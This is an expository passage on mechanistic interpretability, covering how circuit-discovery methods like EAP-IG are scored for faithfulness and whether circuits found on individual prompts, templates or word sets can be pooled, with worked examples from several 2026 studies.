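EAP-IG can misestimate a connection's contribution when the connection's value changes unevenly between the two prompts. Suppose the value rises by 1 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 1, and by 9 in the second half, where the slope is 0. The connection contributes 1 to the output, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 10 by the average slope of 0.5 and gets 5. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each step's slope by the change in that step and gets 1. When they drew new samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits changed about as much as EAP-IG's or less, but they were not consistently more faithful.

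### Faithfulness as a ratio

Let f be the task output, x the original prompt and x′ the altered one. If f_C(x) is the output when only the circuit C responds to the original prompt, then

faithfulness = [ f_C(x) − f(x′) ] / [ f(x) − f(x′) ]

This score is the circuit's change in output divided by the full model's. A circuit with no connections scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A score above 1 means that the circuit's output changes more than the full model's.

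The ratio can be badly misleading for a single prompt, as in this example:

| | Circuit's change | Full model's change | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Second prompt | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The circuit is off by less than 0.1 on both prompts, but the first ratio is 5 because the full model's output barely changes on that prompt. The circuit looks terrible if we take the mean of the two ratios, which is 2.98, but excellent if we take the ratio of the mean changes, which is 0.43/0.41, or 1.05.

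Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They found a separate circuit for each prompt of one template, a sentence pattern with slots for different words. Most of these circuits had ratios close to 1, but one differed from 1 by about 20. For that same prompt, a circuit of only 31 connections differed by 0.27, and some larger circuits differed by about 80. The worst ratios occurred where the full model's change was close to zero, although the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there.

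The measure is only part of the cause. When the overall change on a prompt is small, the most important connections contribute much less than usual but minor ones contribute about the same, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of what the model does. Still, Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the variation between prompts is harmless, and they recommend judging a circuit on many prompts by the ratio of mean changes.

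That ratio can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the full model's change is 0.4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's changes are 0.8 and 0, the ratio of the means is a perfect 1.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, keep the score for each prompt but limit it to the range from 0 to 1:

1 − min( | f(x) − f_C(x) | / | f(x) − f(x′) |, 1 )

On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the ordinary ratio was −1.57, and this score was 0. In the example above, the two prompts score 0 and 0.95. The limit stops one prompt from dominating an average, but an error of 0.08 still gives the first prompt the worst possible score.

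### A circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez also compared single-prompt and dataset-wide circuits on a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". With 1,000 connections of GPT-2 small, circuits found on single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while a circuit found by averaging over the dataset recovered about 65%. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is an average over single prompts and the second describes the dataset as a whole.

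Wu and Barez give two reasons for the difference. First, gradients are noisy, so an irrelevant connection can get a high score on one prompt, and averaging over many prompts reduces such errors. Second, scores for single connections don't capture effects that several connections have only together.

A single prompt may still have a compact circuit even if both reasons hold. In one case, the circuit found on a prompt failed to reproduce the model's output, but circuits found on paraphrases of that prompt succeeded. Wu and Barez therefore generate many candidate circuits and keep the best one. On individual questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, circuits with 1.3% of a small Llama model's connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance. On the astronomy questions, EAP-IG alone needed about 26% of the connections just to beat a random selection.

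The poor result for single prompts was thus largely due to an error in the search method. But choosing the best of many candidates also favours circuits that match the model's output by chance. Such matches can easily occur because a circuit's output on one prompt is a single number, as shown by the prompt on which a circuit with 31 connections did better than much larger ones.

### Different templates, different circuits

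Averaging can help only if the prompts share a circuit. To check whether they do, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates, and found a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. But on a task about completing a range of years, most templates formed a continuum instead of separate groups.

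They also tested one pair of circuits on each other's prompts. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", which could continue with "likes". The table shows the probability of the right verb form minus the probability of the wrong one.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
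| Other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The circuit found on the first prompt made the model prefer the wrong verb form on the second prompt, but the circuit found on the second prompt still worked fairly well on the first.

Averaging scores over such prompts might produce a circuit that omits important connections for both templates. Suppose half of the prompts use each template. Connections a and b each score 1 on the first template and 0 on the second, c and d do the reverse, and e scores 0.6 on every prompt. The averages are 0.5 for the first four and 0.6 for e. A circuit made of the two connections with the highest averages would contain e and one of the others. If the other is a, the circuit lacks b for the first template and both c and d for the second.

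Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They hoped that sparse models, which are trained so that most weights are zero, might use a single circuit for all templates, but found little sign of this. On a task of closing quotation marks in Python code, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary model.

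### Different words, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task and the template fixed and varied how common the words were. In their main task, copying, the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They used four sets of words, from rare to very common, and a fifth, mixed set. With five Pythia models and three samples of prompts per set, this gave 75 circuits.

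The circuits differed by word frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same word set overlapped slightly more than circuits from different sets, by 0.013 to 0.032, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. But much of the variation was noise. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same word set, although each circuit worked about as well on the other samples.

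Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections that appeared for at least three of the five word sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections that appeared for all five sets recovered only 14 to 71%, and did worst in the largest model. The circuits therefore share a pool of partly interchangeable connections rather than one fixed list.

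In another test, they replaced the model's activations on one prompt with those from a prompt in a different word set. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same set. The replacements were most effective in late layers, so this test may be better evidence of how the model represents the answer than of how it finds it.

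They also added each word set's remaining connections to the strict core. Accuracy on the other sets rose 81 to 97% as much as it did on the set the connections came from. They describe the added connections as specific to one word set, but the gains equal the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the added connections probably included some that several sets share. That would make the result less surprising.

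The circuits are also not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words got 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words got only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

A control experiment shows that the tests can detect when mechanisms differ. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token, and confirmed in six models that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Each circuit was nearly perfect on its own rule but averaged 58% accuracy on the other.

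A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers test it. A strict test keeps only the selected connections. A looser and more common test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the circuit includes one of them, the looser test keeps all 50. Switching to the looser test raised the accuracy of the strict core in Pythia-1.4B from about 12% to about 97%, so an incomplete circuit can look almost perfect under this test.

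### How far the two results conflict

These two studies, both from June 2026, seem to disagree about whether different circuits mean different mechanisms, but they varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the nouns and found that circuits continued to work across word sets, while Wu and colleagues found different circuits when the sentence structure changed. Both papers include Pythia-160M and subject–verb agreement, the task on which Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests. Wu and colleagues also report that circuits within one template are usually very similar, which fits the other study well.

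Given the results for word frequency, low overlap alone can't show that two templates use different mechanisms, and Wu and colleagues report testing circuits on each other's prompts for only one pair of templates. Noise is still unlikely to explain why their templates fall into two groups, because it should also have reduced the overlap within each group.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran many more tests of this kind in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. For each of four tasks, including entity binding (recalling which object is in which box), they wrote variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as transferring to another variant unless it did worse there than that variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

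| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Every circuit transferred on sequence completion, which is the same kind of copying that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, so their main task may be unusually uniform. On indirect object identification, both circuits transferred in only 3 of 21 pairs. The results also confirm that overlap is a poor guide to transfer, since its median was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

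However, rewording a prompt does not always change the circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions for rating tasks given to two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In one case, the original and reworded circuits shared 75% of their connections, compared with 65 to 70% for circuits found on two halves of the same data. Rewording an instruction may be a milder change than rearranging the sentence the model has to process.

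How much circuits overlap across prompts also depends on the size of the units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then listed the units that appeared in at least half of those circuits. The listed units made up 88.6% of a typical single-prompt circuit when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

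The large units were consistent partly because they serve many tasks. Removing a task's own heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents behaved much like neurons, so replacing neurons with latents did not make the circuits much more consistent. Li and Subramani also found that two scoring methods produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, lower than the average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

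The evidence so far supports pooling prompts that use different words in the same template more than it supports pooling prompts across templates. It does not establish how many mechanisms a model has for a task. Nobody has yet applied the full set of tests from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to the templates Wu and colleagues studied.

### When to stop pooling

A circuit's high faithfulness on a mixed dataset doesn't show that pooling the prompts was justified. Rai and colleagues combined equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the circuit's faithfulness on each task.

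| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as each task's own circuit, so averaging can produce a circuit that works on both tasks. But 15% of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit. Similarly, keeping all five connections in the earlier example would work for both templates, but it would not show that a and b matter on different prompts from c and d.

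A better rule is to pool two sets of prompts only if each set's circuit also works on the other set. If only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other. In one case, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two failed on three. A single circuit could cover both sets, but it might include steps that the easier prompts don't need.

This rule requires someone to know the sets in advance. Rai and colleagues also tried to find the sets automatically by grouping prompts with similar connection scores and finding a circuit for each group. These groups are an intermediate scope, like the regions of similar inputs in R-LOCO. When they mixed two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. But in GPT-2 small the method split two tasks into seven groups, and the groups for sequence completion did not match that task's known variants.

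Within a single task, grouping was most useful for the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred. It largely separated the variants in all seven, and in four the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by scores was not consistently better than grouping at random. The researchers also had to supply the number of groups, because their automatic criterion produced too many. Researchers can therefore use the method to form hypotheses about where to stop pooling, but they can't yet rely on it to decide.

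The right way to group prompts also depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for single prompts on indirect object identification. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the surface wording. A human label such as "same sentence structure" would therefore give suitable groups for GPT-2 small but overly broad ones for Pythia-160M.

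Franco and colleagues describe each cluster by the circuit closest to all the others in it, which is a circuit their method found on one of the prompts rather than an average. They also record what information passes along each connection. One attention head in GPT-2 small helps produce the right name in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, the signal appears to mark it as the second item in a pair. Comparing only the lists of heads would miss this difference. The researchers did not test each cluster's circuit on the other's prompts. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so these are suggestive rather than conclusive.

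Even within a suitable group of prompts, a simple average may not be the best way to pool results. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small using gradients from several paraphrases of a prompt. Rankings based on simple averages did worse on all six tasks than rankings based on directions the gradients shared. Averaging can lose a shared direction because opposite gradients cancel. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to zero, although both lie along the same line.

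*Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools over different phrasings of one fact and discards internal units whose direction of change differs between phrasings. It then reports two averages, one that favours moderate scores on many phrasings and one that favours high scores on a few. Suppose one unit scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary mean of 1. The first average is 1 for the steady unit and 0.25 for the other. The second is 1 for the steady unit and 2 for the other, so it still picks out a unit that matters for only one phrasing.
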